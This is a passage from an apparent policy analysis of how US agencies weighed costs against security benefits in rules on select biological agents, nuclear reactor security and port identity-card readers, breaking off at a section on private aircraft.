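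Commenters objected to several listings in 2002 and 2003. HHS rejected their arguments at the time and dropped the same agents in 2012.

| Agent | Commenters' argument | 2002 and 2005 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herpes B virus, carried by macaque monkeys | At most 50 human cases in 70 years; drugs work against it | Listed | Removed |
| South American type of eastern equine encephalitis virus | No human case among 6,600 fever patients studied in Peru | Listed | Removed |
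| *Coccidioides* fungi | Unlikely weapon; most infections are not severe | Listed | Removed |
| Monkeypox virus | Does not spread easily to people | Listed | West African type removed |

In 2012, CDC said it was removing herpes B from its list because the virus does not pass easily to humans, recorded infections are few, and licensed drugs can treat it. Commenters had made most of these points by early 2003, and HHS had answered then that the virus causes serious illness, can be grown in large concentrations and can infect people through the air. CDC reported no new evidence against any of HHS's claims when it explained the removal. The main change was the president's instruction to consider a shorter list, which suggests that the burden on researchers had begun to influence decisions even though nobody had measured it. APHIS said openly that it was shortening its list partly "to decrease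 the burden on researchers".

HHS also rejected proposed additions. One commenter wanted to list the prions that cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. These prions are hard to obtain and do not spread by contact, but the commenter argued that even a false claim of having put them in a childhood vaccine could wreck vaccination programs, and that this "remote but extreme risk" justified the cost. HHS replied that prions were not contagious enough to cause mass casualties. Yet HHS based its own account of the rule's benefits on an attack that killed five people with a disease that does not normally pass between people. Nearly all the measured cost of that attack came from contamination and disruption. The commenter may still have been wrong about prions, but HHS judged the proposal by expected deaths while justifying the rule by economic damage.

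APHIS handled the threat more explicitly in 2012. Experts rated each agent on the harm an attack could do, considering deaths, spread, treatments and economic impact. They then rated the risk of deliberate misuse, including whether anyone had made the agent into a weapon or shown interest in doing so. One commenter argued that a bacterium that attacks rice should be removed from the list because American planting methods and weather would keep it from spreading. APHIS kept it, reasoning that somebody had already modified it for use as a weapon and that natural spread was irrelevant. That answer is incomplete, since conditions that stop a disease from spreading also limit the damage from a deliberate release.

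The departments had to weigh laboratories' objections when they considered listing the SARS coronavirus, which caused more than 8,000 cases and 774 deaths in 2002 and 2003. CDC proposed listing it in 2009. All ten commenters objected, arguing that the cost and paperwork would drive expert researchers away from the virus and make the public less safe. In the next round of comments, in 2011 and 2012, three commenters supported the listing, and CDC agreed with them. It cited the virus's severity, the lack of vaccines or proven treatments, and a population that probably had little immunity. Laboratory accidents had led to at least 13 infections, seven of them among infected workers' contacts outside the laboratory.

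CDC knew that 119 institutions held the virus, and that 38 of them might have it or its genetic material without being registered in the program. Each of the 38 had to register, transfer its samples or destroy them. To limit disruption to research, CDC gave them until April 2013 to meet all the requirements. It did not estimate how many would give up the work.

In 2016 HHS added a bacterium closely related to anthrax to the select agent list through an interim final rule. In 2017, after hearing from experts, advisory groups and the public, HHS decided not to make other changes it had proposed to the list. It also issued new requirements on biosafety and on killing the agents in samples before the samples leave a secure laboratory.

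HHS's final rule of December 2024 removed species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, from the select agent list and moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1. HHS decided against adding hantaviruses. In 2002 it had also rejected the hantaviruses that cause a severe lung disease, because they were hard to grow and there was no record of laboratory infections. The factors it considered in 2024 include how stable an agent is in air, how easy it is to produce or alter genetically, how long it persists in the environment, and how heavily an outbreak would burden hospitals. HHS described the threat in more detail than it had in 2002, but the factors did not include the cost to laboratories that study the agents.

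### Research that slowed or stopped

Several universities told HHS in 2003 that its analysis left out the largest cost. They expected fewer institutions to work on listed agents, fewer talented people to enter the field, and some expertise to move abroad. One commenter said that counting lost research productivity and indirect costs would push the total far above $100 million a year.

HHS agreed that it had not tried to quantify lost research and said any estimate would be "highly speculative", but it thought the loss was small. About 200 institutions had transferred or destroyed their agents instead of registering. HHS believed most of them had harmless reasons, such as a grant that had ended or, at a hospital, being able to test equipment with another microbe. It also argued that if a university dropped a line of research, another would probably take it up, especially if a grant paid for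 it.

HHS did not give the number needed to assess the first reason. Two hundred institutions is a large number compared with the 350 that registered, and even if "most" of the 200 did not quit because of the rule, several dozen could have. Each of those departures also appears as a saving in an estimate that includes only compliance costs, because an institution that gives up its anthrax no longer pays to guard it. HHS considered whether such departures explained the drop from $41 million to $16 million, and concluded from its experience with registration that they did not.

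The second reason covers only research that moves from one laboratory to another, but research that continues in the same laboratory at a slower pace may be the larger loss. Beatrice Dias and colleagues looked for such a slowdown in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They analyzed the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 Act and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not on the list, as a control.

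The field had grown, with more papers each year, more scientists writing them, and more institutions working together. Research had not concentrated in a few large centers, although some had feared it would. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with the control, and each paper took roughly two to five times as much grant money as before.

That ratio probably overstates the effect of the rules. Federal biodefense funding rose steeply after the letters, and a field that suddenly receives far more money will spend some of it on new buildings, equipment and staff before the papers appear. The *Klebsiella* control does not correct for this, because funding for that research had no comparable surge. Two agents are also a small sample, and counting papers gives a vaccine trial the same weight as a short note. The growth in total output is also weak evidence that the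 rules were harmless, since the extra money could explain it.

Even a small part of the effect would matter compared with HHS's estimate. Suppose the government spends $200 million a year on research with listed agents (an invented figure) and the rules raise the cost of each experiment by 10 percent. The same money would then buy only as much research as $182 million did before. That is a loss of $18 million a year, though HHS may have already counted some of it as compliance spending. If the cost of each experiment doubled, which is the low end of what Dias and colleagues found, the loss would be $100 million a year. At $100 million a year, the break-even rate for an attack like that of 2001 would be one every 50 years instead of one every 314.

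Lost research also differs from the cost of a fence, because work on these agents produces the vaccines, drugs and tests that would limit the harm from an attack or a natural outbreak. If the rules delay a vaccine, they make a successful attack less likely but more damaging. A break-even calculation can include this by raising the loss from each remaining attack, but someone must first estimate the delay. In their summaries of the 2012 rules, two years after the study appeared, the departments mentioned only "certain operational costs" to the institutions they regulated.

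## When did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leave cost out of security decisions?

DHS, TSA and HHS all had to argue that their security rules were worth the cost, even when they could describe the benefits but not quantify them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, works under a law that sometimes forbids it to weigh cost. It left cost out of the emergency orders it sent to reactor owners after September 11, and still leaves it out whenever it judges a measure necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. To require more protection than that at an existing plant, it must show that the gain justifies the cost. For security measures, it has mostly made that case in words rather than numbers.

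### Adequate protection and the backfit rule

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC may license a nuclear plant only if it will adequately protect public health and safety. The Act also lets the NRC require more protection than that. In 1985 the NRC adopted a cost test for backfits, which are new requirements for plants it has already licensed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter nuclear safety, sued over the test.

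In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck down the 1985 rule because its wording left room for the NRC to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. The judges held that the Act forbids this, but that the NRC may consider cost when deciding whether to go further. The NRC rewrote the backfit rule in 1988, and the same court upheld it in 1989. The NRC now works through three questions:

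1. Does the change alter what an existing plant must do? If it affects only future applicants, the backfit rule generally does not apply.
2. Is the change necessary for adequate protection, or to make a plant comply with requirements it already has? If so, the NRC can impose it without a cost test.
3. If not, would it substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and would that increase justify the cost? The NRC can impose it only if both answers are yes.

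Whether the NRC can weigh cost against safety therefore depends largely on what counts as adequate protection, which the NRC has never defined with a number. It decides case by case, and the court accepted that in 1989. Even where the NRC cannot trade safety against money, cost can affect how a plant reaches the required level. If there are several ways to reach it, the owner can ordinarily pick the cheapest, and the NRC may consider cost if it has to prescribe one.

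The NRC bases the required level of security on a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers, weapons and tactics that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. It keeps the details classified. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) traces the concept's history in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). Since 1967, owners have not had to defend against an "enemy of the United States", which chiefly means a foreign military. In April 2003, the NRC raised the threat to "the largest reasonable threat against which a regulated private guard force" should have to defend. Cost may still affect what counts as "reasonable", because what the NRC can expect of private guards depends partly on how many a company can afford.

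Critics told Congress and the NRC that the threat leaves out weapons terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades, and falls short of the worst attack that intelligence agencies consider credible. In January 2009 the NRC's staff proposed giving the hypothetical attackers more capabilities. The proposal failed on a 2–2 vote of the commissioners, according to press reports that CRS cites.

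The NRC has a direct test of security, which DHS lacked for chemical plants. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to get into each nuclear plant and simulate damage to a "target set" of vital equipment. In 2012 the attackers simulated damage to a complete target set in one of 23 exercises. That result is consistent with a true failure rate from under 1 percent to about 22 percent, and plants know the exercises are coming. Still, by comparing exercises before and after a rule, the NRC could estimate how much the rule lowers an attack's chance of success, a figure that analysts have to assume in most break-even analyses.

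### How the orders became the baseline

The NRC did not need to apply a cost test to the security orders it issued after the September 11 attacks, because it treated them as necessary for adequate protection. It also did not take public comment first. It sent reactor owners the first and largest order on February 25, 2002, and three more in 2003 on background checks, guard training and the design basis threat. According to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), owners responded with more patrols and guards, new barriers, and vehicle checks farther from the buildings. The NRC had approved every plant's revised security plan by October 29, 2004.

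The NRC had always meant to replace the orders with a permanent rule. It proposed one in October 2006 and published the final version on March 27, 2009. By then the guards and barriers that the orders required were in place, and the NRC counted them in the baseline. Its analysis priced only what the rule added:

| Cost to industry of the 2009 rule | All sites | Average site |
|---|---|---|
| Once | $115.71 million | $1.78 million |
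| Every year after that | $38.65 million | $594,600 |

These figures come from GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). If the one-time cost is spread over 20 years at a 7 percent discount rate, the total is about $50 million a year. The money would pay for measures such as a cybersecurity plan, a backup alarm station that can do everything the main one does, video recording at the perimeter, and defenses against boats.

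Using the orders as the baseline was legitimate, since they would have stayed in force without the rule. But it meant that the public never saw, in this analysis, what the whole increase in reactor security after 2001 had cost. The effect is easier to see in a smaller rule on safeguards information, the sensitive but unclassified details of how a plant protects itself. In its *Draft Revised Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2007), the NRC measured that rule's cost against two baselines:

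| Baseline | Cost at 7 percent | Cost at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Orders already in force | $9.1 million | $10.9 million |
| Before any orders | $15.8 million | $18.8 million |

Using the orders as the baseline lowers the estimated cost by about 42 percent. The NRC also published the higher estimates "for informational purposes only", which is more than most agencies do. But it described the benefits in the same words for both baselines, although the extra $6.7 million to $7.9 million should have bought some extra security. It ran no backfit test on this rule because it considered any new duties necessary for adequate protection.

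### Options for the 2009 rule

The NRC compared the costs and benefits of the additions in the 2009 rule, and had to, because it could not call them necessary for adequate protection. One commenter pointed out that the threat had not changed since 2005. In its *Integrated Comment Responses Supporting Final Rule* (2008), the NRC agreed and said it justified the additions as safety improvements worth their cost under the backfit rule. The comments show at least four options for reactor security:

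| Option | Supporters | NRC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the orders and issue no rule | None recorded; this was the baseline | Orders were interim, and the old rules did not suit new reactors |
| Write the orders into the rules and add nothing | Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, and other industry commenters | This would waste what the NRC had learned since 2003 |
| Write in the orders and add new measures | NRC | Adopted |
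| Go further than the proposal | Commenters who thought it preserved "an inadequate status quo" | The additions already went beyond current practice |

GAO gives costs only for the adopted rule. Because the orders were the baseline, those costs are roughly what it would cost to move from the industry's option to the NRC's, which is the incremental comparison Circular A-4 recommends. But the comparison has no estimate of the incremental benefit. The NRC listed better assurance that plants could defeat an assault, better intrusion detection, and more effective training and background checks, and concluded that these benefits justified the costs. The list doesn't show whether the benefits together amount to the "substantial" increase that the backfit rule requires.

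A break-even figure would have helped. If a successful attack on a reactor did $100 billion of damage (an assumed figure), the additions, at $50 million a year, would break even by preventing one such attack in 2,000 years across all the country's plants. If they stopped one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, breaking even would require such an attack about every 200 years. That might well have persuaded skeptics, but they would also have asked whether measures added on top of the orders could plausibly stop one in ten. The Commission could have used the mock attacks to answer that question.

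Plant owners complained that the NRC had underestimated the costs. The NRC raised some of its estimates and added the cost of rewriting every plant's security documents. When one commenter asked how a new requirement could affect only some sites, the NRC replied that the others already had the feature, though nobody had required it. CISA later reasoned the same way about fences at chemical plants, but the NRC made the correction before issuing its rule. White House officials checked none of this, because the NRC was exempt from their review in 2009.

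In other security analyses, the NRC compared few options. In 2007 it compared the safeguards information rule only with leaving the orders in place. The *Regulatory Analysis of Proposed Rule, 10 CFR Parts 50, 52, and 73* (2006) covers a proposal that designers of new reactors assess security early. It considers one option besides doing nothing, because the commissioners had already directed the staff to write that rule. The staff had given them several options in 2003, so the main comparison took place three years before the analysis. The proposal would have cost industry $9.16 million over 20 years, at a 7 percent discount rate, and the NRC did not quantify its benefits. The commissioners dropped it in 2007 and turned to aircraft impacts.

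### New reactors, old reactors and airliners

Designers of older reactors planned for hurricanes and earthquakes but did not analyze a deliberate crash by a large airliner. In September 2002, the Arab television station al-Jazeera broadcast an interview that included a statement that Al Qaeda had first planned to include a nuclear plant among its 2001 targets. The NRC nevertheless left aircraft out of the design basis threat in its 2007 revision. It argued that a private guard force cannot reasonably be held responsible for stopping an airliner and that the military and other federal agencies provide that defense.

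The NRC then treated new and existing reactors differently. In February 2009 the commissioners voted 3–1 to require designers of every new reactor to analyze the impact of an airliner, even if the NRC had already certified the design. The designer must show that, with little action by the operators, the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would stay cooled or its pool would stay intact. The NRC had originally proposed to cover only uncertified designs, but extended the rule after public comment.

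For existing reactors, the NRC rejected a proposal to surround plants with barriers of steel beams and cables, which supporters called "beamhenge". It relied instead on a requirement from the 2002 order that each plant have plans to keep the core, containment and spent fuel pool cool after a fire or explosion destroys a large area of the site. It later wrote this requirement into the 2009 security rule.

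The Commission argued that these plans were enough. Its former chairman, Nils Diaz, said unpublished NRC studies confirmed that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. Industry representatives added that reactors are small, low targets and that a plane that broke through the containment would probably not reach the reactor itself. Critics answered that the September 11 attacks had made a deliberate crash one of the most plausible forms of attack. They thought plans for fighting fires afterwards were a poor substitute for keeping the plane out.

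CRS reports no estimate from either side of what the barriers would have cost or how much risk they would have removed. Without those figures, the NRC's classification of the threat decided the matter. Strengthening a plant costs far less at the design stage than after it is operating. Westinghouse, a reactor maker, had already proposed in May 2007 to line the concrete shield around its new AP1000 reactor with steel plates. The backfit rule protects only existing plants from demands to add such barriers. If the NRC had judged that adequate protection included surviving an airliner's impact, the 1987 ruling would have obliged it to require that at existing plants too, whatever the cost. By placing aircraft beyond the design basis threat and calling the new requirement an extra margin of safety, it could require more of future plants without reopening the question for existing ones.

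Cost counted against a proposal to move spent fuel sooner from pools into dry casks, which need no water. In 2005 the National Academy of Sciences found that terrorists could, with difficulty, attack the pools where plants keep used fuel, and that a resulting fire could release large amounts of radioactive material. It recommended that the NRC consider moving the fuel sooner, but the NRC disagreed. After the Fukushima accident, NRC staff reviewed the question again and reported in November 2013 that faster transfer would bring "only a minor or limited safety benefit" that did not warrant the cost. The staff relied partly on a study of earthquakes, whose frequency geologists can estimate. The New York attorney general's office, among others, argued that the NRC had underestimated the risk of an accident. Neither the earthquake study nor that objection shows how likely an attack is.

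### Can an agency ignore a risk it cannot calculate?

The lack of a probability for an attack became an issue in court under another statute, the National Environmental Policy Act. The act requires an agency to study the environmental effects of a major decision, such as licensing a reactor, before making it. The NRC refused to include terrorism in these studies. It argued, among other reasons, that an attack was too remote a consequence of a license and that an analysis would be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk.

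San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California, challenged this refusal when the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant wanted to store spent fuel there in dry casks. In June 2006 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for the group. The judges pointed out that the NRC had spent years ordering plants to prepare for terrorists, which suggested that it did not consider the risk negligible. The court said the agency must consider any risk that is more than negligible, even if it can only describe the risk in words.

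The ruling changed less than the group hoped. The NRC reissued the Diablo Canyon study in May 2007 with a discussion of terrorism and still concluded that the storage site would have no significant environmental effect. In 2011 the same court rejected a second challenge from the group. The NRC continued to leave terrorism out of its environmental reviews for plants outside the western states.

In March 2009 the Third Circuit rejected New Jersey's request that the NRC study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing its license. The court openly disagreed with the Ninth Circuit and held that renewing a license is not a close enough cause of an attack, because the terrorists' own act and the government's failure to stop them come in between. It added that the NRC had already found that an attack would do no more damage than the severe accidents the agency had studied. The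 court ruled mainly on causation. It did not hold that an agency may treat a risk as zero because it has no number for it, so it did not directly contradict the Ninth Circuit on that point. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental studies, which may make it harder for a court to rule as the Ninth Circuit did in 2006.

A third case, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), concerned how much protection was required. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and others challenged the 2007 design basis threat because it left out attacks by aircraft. The Ninth Circuit, which had ruled against the NRC three years earlier, ruled for it this time. The judges accepted that the plants' plans for fires and explosions, together with the federal government's defense of the skies, could provide adequate protection. In its 2006 and 2009 rulings, the court required the NRC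 to discuss an attack but let it decide how much protection the public should have, as judges often do when they review an agency's technical judgments.

### How the analysis for advanced reactors counted savings

Since about 2018 the NRC has mostly been considering whether to relax its security requirements. Developers of small reactors, and of reactors that use coolants other than ordinary water, argue that their designs are less dangerous and need fewer guards. The commissioners approved work on a rule for these reactors in 2018. In its *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2024), the NRC compared two options. It could keep the existing rules and consider exemption requests one at a time, or it could amend the rules to include alternatives for qualifying reactors. The alternatives covered barriers, the backup alarm station and the number of armed responders on site.

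The NRC estimated that writing the alternatives into the rules would save a net $80,000 at a 7 percent discount rate. Industry would save $340,000 on exemption requests. The NRC would save $200,000 on reviewing them but spend $460,000 on writing the rule. An uncertainty analysis gave an 83 percent chance that the rule would save more than it cost.

That total excludes much larger savings. Companies would save more than $200 million at a 7 percent discount rate, or $400 million at 3 percent, mostly by employing fewer armed responders and moving the backup alarm station off site. The NRC left these savings out because companies could also get them through exemptions, so they were the same under both options. The $80,000 is therefore only the saving on paperwork. The baseline already assumed that companies could reduce their guards, a choice with at least 2,500 times as much money at stake.

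Excluding the $200 million in savings is correct only if the NRC would grant every exemption as readily as it would approve the same measures under a rule. The NRC described the rule as the "more predictable" way to get the savings. If some companies would fail to get an exemption without the rule, or would not ask for one, part of the savings should be attributed to the rule, along with any reduction in security that comes with it. The NRC avoided putting a dollar value on that reduction by requiring that a reactor using the alternatives still meet the same overall standard of protection.

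### The 2026 rewrite

On May 23, 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise all its regulations. For security, he asked it to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC, which had by then lost its exemption from White House review, sent a draft security rule to OIRA on May 18, 2026. OIRA cleared it about three weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News reported. The NRC published the proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), on June 26 and took comments for a month, about half the time agencies should ordinarily allow. Its main changes for reactors would be:

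| Requirement | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the plant's defense plan needs; police or other off-site forces could fill the role |
| Result to prevent | Significant core damage or sabotage of spent fuel | A release above set radiation doses |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each shift member's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |
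| Standard of confidence | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |

A plant that wanted to rely only on off-site responders would need the Commission's approval first. A reactor whose design would prevent a release above the dose limits without any action by guards or operators would be exempt from most of the physical security rules. Existing plants could keep their present arrangements.

The NRC estimated that industry and the agency would save $561 million over 30 years at a 7 percent discount rate, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent. These totals cover the whole proposal, including changes to drug testing and spent fuel storage sites. The savings came to about $45 million to $52 million a year, too little for OIRA to class the rule as economically significant.

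In its published summary, the NRC counts no loss of security against these savings because it reasons that plants will still provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The break-even method can show how large a loss would cancel the savings. If a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage, as assumed earlier, savings of $45 million a year would cover the added risk as long as the changes led to fewer than one additional successful attack in about 2,200 years. A supporter could find that easy to believe for fewer lighting requirements but hard to believe for fewer guards. With only a single total for the whole proposal, readers cannot judge the two changes separately.

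In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at UCS, said the aim of the proposed changes was "simply to save reactor owners money". UCS objected that local police may arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists, and that the new goal would tolerate a larger release than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The second objection has a sound basis. The dose limit at the edge of a reactor site is 25 rem, and the NRC estimated that the highest dose anyone at the edge of the Three Mile Island site could have received was under 0.1 rem. The NRC answers that existing reactors would meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage, but the proposal would no longer require them to meet it that way.

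Supporters consider that flexibility the purpose of the proposal. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, wrote that the proposal handles those reactors' security responsibly without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear power. The industry has also long argued that the ten-responder minimum is a poor measure of real defenses. Before 2014, the industry counted more than 5,000 guards at 65 sites, or about 75 per site across all shifts.

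The 1987 ruling still bars the NRC from lowering adequate protection to save money, though the agency may remove requirements that go beyond adequate protection if they cost too much. The change from "high" to "reasonable" assurance is therefore legally risky. The NRC holds that the two terms mean the same thing, as its commissioners decided in 2016 when they warned against applying security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. An opponent in court would probably argue that having ten fewer guards is a real reduction in protection, whichever term is used.

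The NRC also used adequate protection to justify a stricter part of the proposal, which could impose new security duties on reactor owners who store certain moderately sensitive nuclear materials outside a plant's most heavily guarded areas. Because the NRC considers these duties necessary for adequate protection, it does not have to show that they are worth their cost. UCS welcomed stronger protection against theft of fuel more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel, which it considers useful to terrorists trying to build a bomb.

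In April 2026 the NRC also proposed easing the rules for guarding dangerous radioactive materials, in *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026). Its staff has recommended replacing eight security inspection procedures with two, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. By September 3 the NRC had nearly finished proposing the rules that the president's order called for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* (2026). The reactor security rule was still a proposal on October 22, a month before the order's deadline for final rules. That day the NRC said a rule on using test data from government reactor projects was the first major change to its reactor regulations to become final under the order, according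 to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026).

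## When did comparing options change a security rule?

The NRC often compared its preferred rule with only one alternative, so the comparison was unlikely to change its decision. Comparisons can be more useful when the options differ mainly in who must comply. An agency can then move a weight limit or a sales cutoff without redesigning the rule, and estimate the cost at each setting. Who must comply was the central choice in four federal security rules proposed since 2008, which covered card readers at ports, private aircraft, food factories and reports of cyberattacks. In each case, organized opposition and Congress could also change the outcome.

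### Which ports needed card readers

A 2007 rule requires anyone who enters the secure areas of a regulated port or ship without an escort to have a federal identity card, which TSA issues after a background check. More than 2 million people hold one, according to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026). The rule let guards check the card by eye. Coast Guard's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC)--Reader Requirements* (2016) lists the weaknesses of that check: a thief who resembles the photograph can use a stolen card, a guard cannot see that TSA has canceled a card, and a good forgery may pass. An electronic reader checks TSA's list of canceled cards and compares the holder's fingerprint with the one stored on the card.

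Congress decided in 2006 that ports would use card readers, and left the Coast Guard to decide which ports needed them. In 2009 the Coast Guard suggested sorting sites into three risk groups and requiring readers in the top two, Groups A and B. Its 2013 proposal required them only in Group A, and so did the final rule of August 2016. Group A covers sites that handle certain dangerous cargoes in bulk and sites that receive ships certified to carry more than 1,000 passengers.

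The Coast Guard published a cost and a break-even figure for the final rule and five alternatives:

| Option | Facilities | Ships | Annualized cost ($ million) | Average loss per attack ($ billion) | Must prevent one attack every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule | 525 | 1 | 21.9 | 5.0 | 229 years |
| 2013 proposal | 532 | 38 | 21.9 | 5.0 | 229 years |
| Proposal, with all Group A ships except barges | 532 | 138 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 223 years |
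| Proposal, plus container terminals | 651 | 38 | 26.0 | 4.2 | 160 years |
| Proposal, plus refineries, petroleum storage and other hazardous bulk sites | 1,174 | 38 | 44.1 | 2.2 | 50 years |
| Groups A and B, as suggested in 2009 | 2,173 | 38 | 78.1 | 1.6 | 21 years |

This comparison is fuller than the one for body scanners, where TSA calculated a break-even figure for only two of five options. Unlike the border document figures, these figures do not automatically favor the cheapest option, because the average loss falls as the rule reaches less dangerous sites.

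The Coast Guard estimated the loss from three kinds of attack that require getting into the site: a truck bomb, an armed assault team, and a person carrying explosives. It counted only deaths and serious injuries, at $9.1 million per death, so the average loss of $5.0 billion is equivalent to about 550 deaths. The estimate is too low in that it leaves out property damage and wider economic harm, but it is too high for a typical attack because it uses the worst consequence at each site.

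The break-even figures do not account for the share of attacks that readers would stop. A fingerprint check will not do much to delay truck bombers who are ready to force their way past guards and barriers. If readers stopped one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, such attacks would have to occur about every 23 years for the final rule to break even. The Coast Guard also expressed its result as a required cut of 0.4 percent in the yearly likelihood of a successful attack, but the figure is really 0.44 percentage points. If the chance of a successful attack on any of these sites were 1 percent a year, readers would have to cut it by almost half.

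The table also lacks an incremental comparison. Extending the 2013 proposal to Group B would have cost another $56.2 million a year and protected 1,641 more facilities. To judge that step, readers need the average loss at Group B sites alone, which they cannot work out from the published averages. Multiplying each average by the number of facilities should give a total that grows as the rule adds sites, but the total falls from $2.67 trillion to $2.60 trillion when 642 petroleum and hazardous sites join the original 532. The averages must therefore be weighted in some other way.

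### What moved the line

The Coast Guard gave a separate reason for rejecting each wider option, and break-even figures played a small part. It left out container terminals because the main danger there is what a container holds, which a card reader cannot detect. This is its strongest argument, since it concerns whether the measure works. It exempted ships with small crews, on an advisory committee's recommendation, because the crew members know each other. It kept petroleum sites out because they ranked below Group A in a separate scoring of overall risk, despite the severe consequences of an attack. For Group B, it cited both a study showing a clear gap in risk between the groups and the much less favorable break-even figure.

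The Coast Guard's decision to drop Group B is the best evidence in these four cases that comparing options changed a rule. The decision removed about three-quarters of the facilities from the rule, and the Coast Guard said it had chosen a smaller population after conducting its impact analysis. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Coast Guard had also taken comments on the 2009 version before narrowing the rule.

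Changes after 2013 came more from the comments. Barge operators all opposed readers at the areas where they park and assemble barges. The Coast Guard disputed most of their arguments about cost and remoteness, then exempted barge areas that have no secure area to guard. It also raised the crew size below which a ship is exempt, which cut the number of ships covered from 38 to one. Together these changes did not measurably reduce the cost. In the Coast Guard's table, the 2013 version costs $153.5 million over ten years and the final rule $153.8 million, although the Coast Guard called the final rule the lowest-cost alternative. The estimated cost was still about $5.1 million a year lower than in 2013, probably because readers had become cheaper.

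Owners gained more from a change in the form of the rule, which let them connect a fingerprint scanner to their existing entry system instead of buying an approved reader. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Eases Final Rule on TWIC Readers* attributes this concession to industry pressure. The Coast Guard assumed in its estimates that every site would buy readers, so the estimates leave out the savings from this option.

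### The option the Coast Guard did not price

Every alternative in the table covered at least as many sites as the final rule, although under Circular A-4 agencies should also analyze a less strict option. The chemical industry complained that the final rule applied more broadly than the 2013 proposal, and in May 2017 it petitioned the Coast Guard to require card readers only at sites that transfer dangerous cargo to or from ships. The final rule also requires them at waterfront plants that keep such cargo but never move it by water. The 2016 table doesn't show what the petitioners' option would cost or how much protection it would give up.

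Congress had its own doubts. In May 2013, GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2013) had called the results of a trial of the readers unreliable and urged DHS to reassess the security benefits. The Coast Guard replied that it fundamentally disagreed and went ahead. The later steps appear in the Coast Guard's *TWIC-Reader Requirements; Second Delay of Effective Date* (2024):

- In December 2016, four months after the final rule, Congress ordered an independent assessment of the card program, including its costs and benefits.
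- In August 2018, Congress barred the Coast Guard from applying the reader rule until at least 60 days after it received the assessment.
- In March 2020, the Coast Guard put off the requirement for sites with dangerous cargo until May 2023.
- In December 2022, Congress barred the Coast Guard from applying it to those sites before May 2026.
- In October 2024, the Coast Guard put it off again, until May 2029.

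A research center that RAND runs for DHS published the assessment in August 2019, and TSA and the Coast Guard wrote a plan to correct the program's faults, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2021). The Coast Guard then commissioned a second RAND study, which it received in July 2022. For that study, RAND counted the sites with dangerous cargo, modeled the risk at each, and compared the rule's costs and benefits, according to HSToday. When the study arrived, the Coast Guard was still considering how to apply the rule, which it had issued six years earlier.

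The delay covers 370 of the 525 facilities, leaving 155. The 2016 analysis counted the same number of passenger terminals, and they accounted for only 14 percent of its estimated spending on equipment and installation. GAO reported in July 2026 that the requirement currently applies only to cruise ship terminals and that the Coast Guard is reconsidering how it judges risk at sites with dangerous cargo. If the 2029 date holds, those sites will get readers 23 years after Congress first called for them.

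The Coast Guard may have better evidence by then. GAO counted 83 violations of the card rules from fiscal 2019 to 2024, including cases of unescorted people entering secure areas. The Coast Guard did not share these records with its inspectors. The records could help show how often visual checks let the wrong person in, which the 2016 analysis did not estimate.

For this rule, then, the agency's comparison probably decided the coverage on paper, and industry and Congress decided how much of it took effect.

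### Private aircraft and the weight limit

In October 2008 TSA proposed to extend airline-style security to private flying. *Large Aircraft Security Program, Other Aircraft Operator Security Program* would have applied to every operator, corporate or personal, of an aircraft with a maximum takeoff weight above 12,500 pounds. Operators would have had to adopt a security program, accept audits, and pay approved companies to check their passengers against terrorist watchlists. The trade publication AIN (2008) reported that 315 airports would also need a security program and that the weight limit would cover large helicopters. TSA said it wanted to make it harder to use these aircraft as weapons or to transport dangerous people or materials.

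The weight limit was the natural thing to vary because heavier aircraft carry more fuel and do more damage. The airliners that struck the World Trade Center weighed more than twenty times as much as the smallest plane covered by the proposal. Lowering the limit adds mostly light aircraft, each of which needs a security program but could do less harm. TSA already had another threshold available, because the proposal included additional measures for commercial passenger planes above about 100,000 pounds.

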